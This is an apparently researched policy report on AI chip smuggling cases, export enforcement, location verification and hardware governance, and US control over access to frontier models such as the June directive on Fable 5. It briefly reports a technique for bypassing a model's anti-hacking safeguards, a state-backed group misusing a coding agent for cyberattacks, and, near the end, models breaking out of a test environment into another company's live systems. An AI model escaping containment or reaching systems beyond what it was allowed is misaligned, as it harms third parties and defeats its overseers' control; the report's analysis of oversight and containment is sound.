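The largest criminal case became public on 19 March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced AI chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) identifies one of them as a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the defendants sold servers through a pass-through company that hid the real customers, and misled inspectors with false documents and dummy equipment. Police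 arrested two of them, and the third was a fugitive when the charges were announced.

According to Epoch AI, the indictment covers $2.5 billion in sales to the pass-through company but specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public, which shows that officials could stop further deliveries once they suspected a buyer. If the allegations are true, however, they also show the limits of an inspection that confirms only that some equipment is present.

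Guilty pleas provide firmer evidence but smaller totals. In the case described earlier, the $160 million covers all the chips that Hao Global, the Texas company, exported or tried to export. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $44 million, so counting the full $160 million as successful smuggling would give far too high an estimate.

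Megaspeed is a more ambiguous case. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had located the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them are in China.

The investigation also needed help from Singapore, where Megaspeed was based. American agents carried out their June 2025 end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments (Department of Justice (2026)). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed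 offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

### Enforcement and the whistleblower bill

BIS is small for this task. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million, less than a tenth of the sales in the Super Micro indictment. It had to police every kind of controlled good with only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, some covering several countries. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends more investigators, officers posted in transit countries, and joint investigations with customs authorities in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, but this only slightly narrows the gap between the agency's resources and its task.

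Prosecutions and fines have increased. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. The Commerce Department says export-control penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*). But this rise is a poor measure of success against smugglers, because the penalties cover all export controls and about $95 million of the 2025 total came from one settlement with Cadence, the chip-design software company.

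Caputo and Curi also report that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the head of BIS of helping Nvidia work around the controls and ignoring signs of smuggling. The Commerce Department rejects this and points to the higher penalties. Whether or not the accusation is true, enforcement depends on an agency's willingness to act as well as its size.

According to Bill Sponsor's summary of the House version, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers from a dedicated fund if their original information about violations led to a fine. BIS would set up a secure online portal, investigate reports and tell whistleblowers the outcome. The bill would also protect whistleblowers' identities and forbid employers to retaliate.

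Paying whistleblowers is a sensible response to the weakness of customs records. A customs officer who sees thousands of declarations may miss a false one, but the scheme behind it usually needs accountants, warehouse workers and sales staff, any of whom may know where the goods are going. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has run a similar programme since 2011 and has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

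The programme would probably work best against companies with American assets, since BIS can share a fine only after collecting it, and a shell company abroad may have nothing to pay it with. American law would also offer little practical protection to employees in other countries whose employers have no American business, even though they may know the most about what happened after the first sale.

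The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had endorsed the bill, urged the House to follow quickly, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April. After the Senate vote, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page on wtfvote.us, an unofficial tracker, listed the Senate bill as "held at the desk", meaning it was waiting for the House to act.

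Congress may also pass chip measures through the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want to add to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is not yet clear whether the whistleblower programme will be among them.

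## Checking where AI chips are after sale

Customs records list where a seller said a chip was going, but after two or three resales the authorities may not know where it is. Location verification checks whether a chip is in the country its export licence allows. The most promising version times how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

### From delay to distance

Suppose a company in Malaysia has lawfully bought 1,000 American AI chips, and an organisation that checks their location runs a server at a known address in Kuala Lumpur. This landmark server sends one chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret value stored in its hardware, and sends back the signature. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip and records how long the exchange took.

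No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2,

where d is the distance between chip and server, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the return journey. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km.

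Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so this chip is not in China. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km, still short of Hainan.

The chip is probably much closer than the limit. Cables do not run in straight lines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these account for 8 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. But the server measures only the total time, so it has to keep the looser limit. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the random delay.

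Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around one server, so the chip must be inside all the circles. If two servers are 1,500 km apart and each places the chip within 1,000 km, the circles overlap in an area about a seventh the size of either. The precision a regulator needs depends on geography. At fibre speed, a server beside a data centre 100 km from a restricted border must receive a reply within one millisecond to show that the chip is not across the border.

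Much of the hardware needed to check a chip's location already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 during manufacture, which the chip can use to prove its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used landmark servers rented from Google's cloud. Nvidia has also built its own version and shown it privately. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes it as an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip is operating in.

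### Four criteria

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges methods of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, this means that a regulator can confirm the result, that the result is precise enough to tell an allowed country from a forbidden one, that a dishonest owner would find it hard to falsify, and that the regulator can repeat the check.

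In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods that CSET reviewed, including satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software, fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The reasons in the table below, and the whole row on company declarations, are inferences from how each method works.

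| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | High, because the server takes the measurement | Often hundreds of kilometres, better with nearby servers | High while the chip's key stays secret | Automatic and frequent |
| Physical inspection | High, because an inspector sees the chip | Exact on the day of the visit | High if the inspector identifies each chip | Possible, but slow and expensive |
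| Company declaration | Low without a separate check | Exact if the company is honest and well informed | Low | Easy and cheap |
| Satellite positioning | Limited, because the reading comes from the owner's equipment | A few metres outdoors, poor inside a data centre | Low | Automatic where there is reception |

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips, even though every phone has it. According to Transformer, the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

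Physical inspection is the most convincing method and the hardest to do often. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends it for high-risk exports but not as a routine. The paper also considers video inspections, which need fewer staff but are easier to stage. Inspectors who only count boxes can be fooled by dummy equipment, as allegedly used in the Super Micro case. Getting a signed reply from each chip would keep them from mistaking an empty case for a server, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

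### Costs and false alarms

CSET concludes that the cost of location verification would be "feasible but non-trivial". It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result is believable because a server can check thousands of chips repeatedly, while every inspection requires someone to travel. But it only ranks the two methods. Whether ping-based checks are worth their cost depends on how much smuggling there is, and estimates of that vary enormously.

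Published estimates of the infrastructure cost are low. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Ansari, the scheme would need several dozen landmark servers. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The difference comes largely from the number of servers, and renting existing ones could reduce it. The top of that range is about 5% of BIS's budget for this year.

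Investigating the results would probably cost more than collecting them. If the system checks a million chips a month and 0.5% fail to respond in time because of repairs, power cuts or network faults, BIS would receive 5,000 false alarms a month, far more than its few officers abroad could follow up. BIS would therefore have to look for patterns. Failures spread across hundreds of established companies are probably ordinary faults, but it would have reason to visit a new company if 5,000 of its chips all stopped responding in the same week.

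CSET's researchers think location verification would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but they say nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that no enforcement method can stop smuggling completely, and that the broad aim is to find and break up the large operations.

### Who should run the system

A check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place only if somebody knows where it should be. An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If each owner had to report on the chips it held, a company that diverted chips would be responsible for reporting on them itself.

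CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and verifying that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a BIS-certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, would be reporting on its own customers and could lose sales as a result. IAPS compatibly proposes a central chip registry, which would give the operator a list to check replies against. Either arrangement would also create a new hub, whose operator would hold a record of where American AI chips are around the world.

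CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, so that the industry can develop and test its own solutions, rather than impose ping-based checks at once. After this trial period, BIS could require the best method or keep the choice open. However, a trial with many separate systems would delay the central record that makes resales traceable.

### What can go wrong

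CSET's researchers favour ping-based checks but write that the method has significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. One is security, because the checks depend on a private key stored on the chip, and a smuggler who has the chip might be able to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware, which would remove the need for a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

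Ansari argues that governments should require evidence of tampering rather than perfect security. In nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, a broken seal is itself a reason to investigate. This standard is sensible for export enforcement, where a regulator mainly needs to know which buyers to look at. It would be riskier for an agreement under which one undetected cluster could do serious harm.

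The system would also give no information about chips without the necessary software, including many of those already in China. Its usefulness depends on what happens after an alert. American officials cannot enter a warehouse in another country on their own authority, and the Megaspeed investigation depended on help from Singapore.

Finally, knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia that answers every challenge promptly may be serving a customer in Shanghai over the internet. The remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with that case through licences and customer checks, so location verification complements those checks but cannot replace them.

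### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but the Chip Security Act would. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the sponsors of the House version included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location verification.

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters about the bill he originally planned, which would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside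 a set area. Despite that clause, people still disagree about whether tracking amounts to a backdoor.

The revised bill also gives the government more time and flexibility. The first version gave it 180 days to act, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Exported chips would then need a security mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law. The Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals.

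Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random or very short-notice ones. The criticism is fair, since an owner who knows the date can prepare. The option of company attestations is more worrying. CSET also wants companies to have a choice of methods at first, but only among those that meet its four criteria, and attestations don't meet them. If the Act becomes law, it could therefore add little more than paperwork.

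The industry's main objection is practical. In July 2025 trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press published a broader criticism, that the bill as first introduced did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

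Foster's account of Nvidia's private position is very different. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said it could technically implement the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports from the interview that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

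Foster is a cosponsor who wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. But his account fits the other evidence, since Nvidia has built location software and researchers have made the method work on its chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes ping-based tracking as using relatively mature methods. The two positions may also be compatible. Nvidia may be able to locate a chip whose owner cooperates, while the industry reasonably doubts that it could track every exported chip within a year, including those whose owners resist. The bill allows for that doubt by requiring only what is practicable.

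In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The most important is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators expect to release the text within days, which will show whether the package includes a location requirement and how strict it is.

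A tracking law would still be useful only if the government wanted to use it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the United States cares about restricting China's access to chips. Washington has since approved sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers, so the chips worth tracking could change whenever the policy does.

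### Measuring and limiting what chips do

Engineers have also proposed hardware that would record what a chip does or stop it, which goes further than checking its location. Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates their readiness on a four-point scale. Some are deployable now, near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research, others still require research and development (R&D), and speculative ones have no clear route to a working system. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms closest to the chip, along with published lead times.

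| Mechanism | What it would do | Maturity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | As little as six months, by an IAPS estimate |
| Workload classification | Let a cloud provider recognise AI training | Deployable with cooperative customers, near-term with others | None where customers cooperate |
| Workload attestation | Let a chip sign a statement of what it ran | Requires R&D | Depends on a future chip generation |
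| On-chip metering | Count a chip's operations | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread |
| Expiring licences in hardware | Slow or stop a chip without a renewed licence | Requires R&D | Similar to metering |
| Joint approval of training | Block a training run until several parties sign | Speculative | No estimate |

Workload classification uses signs such as power use and network traffic to infer what kind of job is running. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but most alarms can still be false when training jobs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about one alarm in six is correct. No one has systematically tested how accurate classifiers are when customers try to evade them.

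Workload attestation would provide much better evidence. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, would sign a statement about the job, such as that it stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing the model or its data. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that existing versions do not cover jobs spread over many chips, and a frontier model trains on thousands. The cryptographic methods are also fixed in the hardware, so owners would have to replace the chip if a method became obsolete. Proof of training, a related idea that also requires R&D, would have the developer save snapshots of the model during training and an inspector rerun parts of the process to check that they match.

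Metering would give regulators a direct count of operations, the unit used in compute thresholds. One design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks over the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks back one another up, but no single casing protects them all. Another design puts one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but could slow the chip and would be a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that Nvidia already includes for debugging. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a hostile owner and suggests using it first for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate.

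Hardware licences would let an authority control chips as well as measure their use. A chip would work only while it held a valid digital certificate, which the authority would renew periodically. In one proposal, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but licences for AI governance would have to withstand tampering by governments with physical access to the chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024) called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Many countries would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that fear, but nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one of them does not respond.

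Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature, and may arrive only after chip manufacturing has spread to more companies and countries. Delay matters more because the stock of chips is growing. If the world's AI computing power triples each year, in line with the CNAS figure for production, and metered chips go on sale after 18 months of development, about five times today's computing power will already exist without meters. If development takes four years, the figure will be 81 times. Growth may well slow before then, but a late start would still leave far more unmetered chips, which could go on training models for years.

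## Government control over access to frontier models

A government can already control who uses a finished model, as long as customers reach it through the developer, whereas chips that can measure or limit their own computation are probably years away. The United States used this control in June 2026, and two of Anthropic's models were unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks.

### How model developers became hubs

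Most organisations that use a frontier model never hold a copy of it. When a patient types a question into a hospital's booking system, the hospital's software sends it to the developer's servers, or to a cloud platform that hosts the model. The server checks the hospital's access key, a filter screens the question, and the model writes an answer. The developer can refuse the question, pass it to a less capable model, limit how many questions the hospital can send, or close the hospital's account. It can also withdraw the model from all users.

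A developer can read its customers' requests, so it can see more than a bank or cloud provider usually does. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. The group had used ordinary commercial accounts, so it had passed Anthropic's customer checks and was detected later through monitoring.

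Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey cite CNAS figures showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries.

Customers can often switch developers in days or weeks by editing and retesting their software, far faster than Nvidia could replace TSMC. Any one developer is therefore a weak chokepoint, unless it alone offers some capability. But the leading developers outside China are all American, so a customer who switches between them remains within reach of US law, as with CHIPS and Fedwire.

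### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model, on 9 June. Mythos 5, a more specialised version, was open only to approved institutions. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive covering both models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies the directive as an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without publishing a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, because American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

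The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon had reported the technique. The company replied that it had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Complying selectively was impractical. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A billing address shows where a customer is, but a company in Ohio may employ French engineers who all use one account, and some requests come from software with no person present. The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips is easier to apply, because a data centre can look up where a corporate customer has its headquarters.

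Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, and that some companies' automated work stopped mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

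However, Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The episode is strong evidence of the government's power, but it shows little about how much damage the government could do by withdrawing an established model for longer.

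On 26 June a second letter allowed selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned on 1 July, and cloud customers regained access to it soon afterwards.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that government testers had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline for everyone while Anthropic built a filter.

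The legal basis was also uncertain. This was the first known use of export controls on access to a running model, and Commerce had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that a foreign user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and Commerce has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have fitted came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned. Anthropic complied at once and the controls ended within weeks, so a court had little time to consider these questions.

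### A request instead of an order

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, says that OpenAI limited the release at the White House's request and that the White House approved the first users, a handful of American organisations. OpenAI complied, but according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it said that government vetting of early users should not become standard practice.

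The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. It had not needed a formal order, much as American pressure alone had made payment companies drop WikiLeaks. But OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

### Licensing in practice

President Trump had signed a much milder executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

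The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but has not published it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a request for information about it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner lists questions that outsiders cannot answer without the text, such as which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

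Conner made the argument at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when a general release can go ahead. Every developer has also seen what the government did to Anthropic, Conner notes. Groups that rarely agree with this left-leaning think tank reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto preapproval regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise".

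Heath, cited above on the law behind SWIFT, argued in Just Security that the order creates no licensing system and could not have created one without authority from Congress. Heath expected the courts to stop the administration if it tried to run one anyway. This is a good account of the law, but the law protects only a developer willing to sue. A company with a finished model loses sales every day it waits, so a request from the White House may work almost as well as a legal requirement.

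"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description, although the system lacks safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime for that reason. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Conner likewise suggests giving the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps reversal by Congress.

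### What is binding and what is proposed

Apart from export controls, the main federal arrangements for reviewing frontier models depend on developers' consent. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

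Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the existing measures. For the directive and the accord, the entries on what the government could see are inferences from how those two measures work.

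| Measure | Status | What the government could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control directive | Binding on the company that receives it | Little, unless a licence requires disclosure | Foreign access, and in June all access |
| June executive order | Voluntary for developers | Models with strong cyber capabilities, up to 30 days early | Nothing by itself |
| September accord | Voluntary | Whatever companies and auditors choose to share | Nothing by itself |
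| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Results of evaluations, but with no binding federal safety standards | Models it considers dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Results of evaluations | Release of any advanced model that it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Work inside companies, through government evaluators based there | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set pace |

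The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A model the regulator hasn't examined stays off the market if the law requires approval, but goes on sale if the regulator only has the power to block it. Requiring approval is safer, but developers lose sales during every delay, and Commerce's slow investigations of chip smuggling give them reason to worry about delays.

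Controls on release also don't cover what happens before it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the humans who had reduced the models' safeguards without properly isolating the models. They conclude that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy and contain their models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with this, because evaluators based inside a company could examine a model before anyone proposed to sell it, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to improve containment even where no evaluator is watching.

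### Countries that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June directive demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. They are concerned about cyber defence. If attackers can use frontier models and a country's own defenders suddenly cannot, the country is worse off than if nobody had the models. Training a rival model is unrealistic for almost every state. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of the 100,000-chip clusters that developers now use at $3–5 billion each. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much. National projects often fail to bring independence anyway, since about 70% of those that CNAS tracks involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

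They recommend several cheaper layers of protection instead:

- negotiated guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies;
- computers at home that can run stored models for government and essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as a fallback;
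- computing capacity shared between countries in a region;
- training and keeping people who can test and operate models, for tens of millions of dollars a year;
- continued spending on basic security, such as patching software and protecting passwords.

Guarantees are the only item on the list that could keep a country connected to the most capable models, but they are hard to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it afterwards, so Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington. A promise of access would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the basis for the June directive. Giving allies a month's notice before cutting off a model the government thinks is dangerous would also give attackers another month to use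 it. An exemption for named cyber-defence agencies seems more achievable, and the letter of 26 June is a loose precedent.

Domestic computers are a better safeguard because no foreign official can withdraw a model that already runs on them, although the computers usually still depend on American chips. Running one copy of a model is relatively cheap. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100 chips, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. At $25,000 each, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million before servers, networking and power. Serving a whole government would take many copies, so Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate is much higher.

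Two of their recommendations also conflict. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. But a government that seeks an American guarantee, as they also recommend, may have to give up its Chinese supplier. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to accept limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

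Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from a single case that might be an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works. Their last recommendation, better patching, is the safest for a small country with limited money, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses. It would be worth paying for even if the US government never withdrew a model again.

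### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

Reliance on a few developers creates a danger even if no government interferes, because their customers may all inherit the same flaw. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a handful of companies build the models other sectors depend on, using substantially overlapping training data. The US standards agency, NIST, calls this an "algorithmic monoculture". The advocacy group makes this danger part of its case for protecting AI as critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

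Suppose a bank uses two models to check each transaction, and each is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases. If half of each model's errors are shared because both learned from the same material, both are wrong in at least 1% of cases, which is at least 25 times as many. A second supplier protects the bank much better against an outage than against a shared mistake.

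The president could make the designation without a new law. It would give AI companies a lead federal agency, bring them under rules for reporting cyber incidents, and let officials identify the most important companies and share intelligence with them. ARI also wants Congress to authorize the executive branch to set security baselines for AI infrastructure.

In 2024 the government declined to designate space systems as a separate sector, partly because they were already part of so many others. The same is true of AI, which weakens the case for designating it. ARI replies, more persuasively, that space already had regulators, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI. The incident reports would be valuable, since an official who sees the same fault at a bank and a hospital can trace it to a shared model. But designation would do little to stop the government from causing another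 withdrawal like the one in June.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has made a complaint similar to that of the dependent states. In early 2026, while negotiating a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

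The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, because the military could come to depend on software whose supplier might limit or alter it. Anthropic wanted to sell to the military while keeping the two limits, and went to court over the designations.

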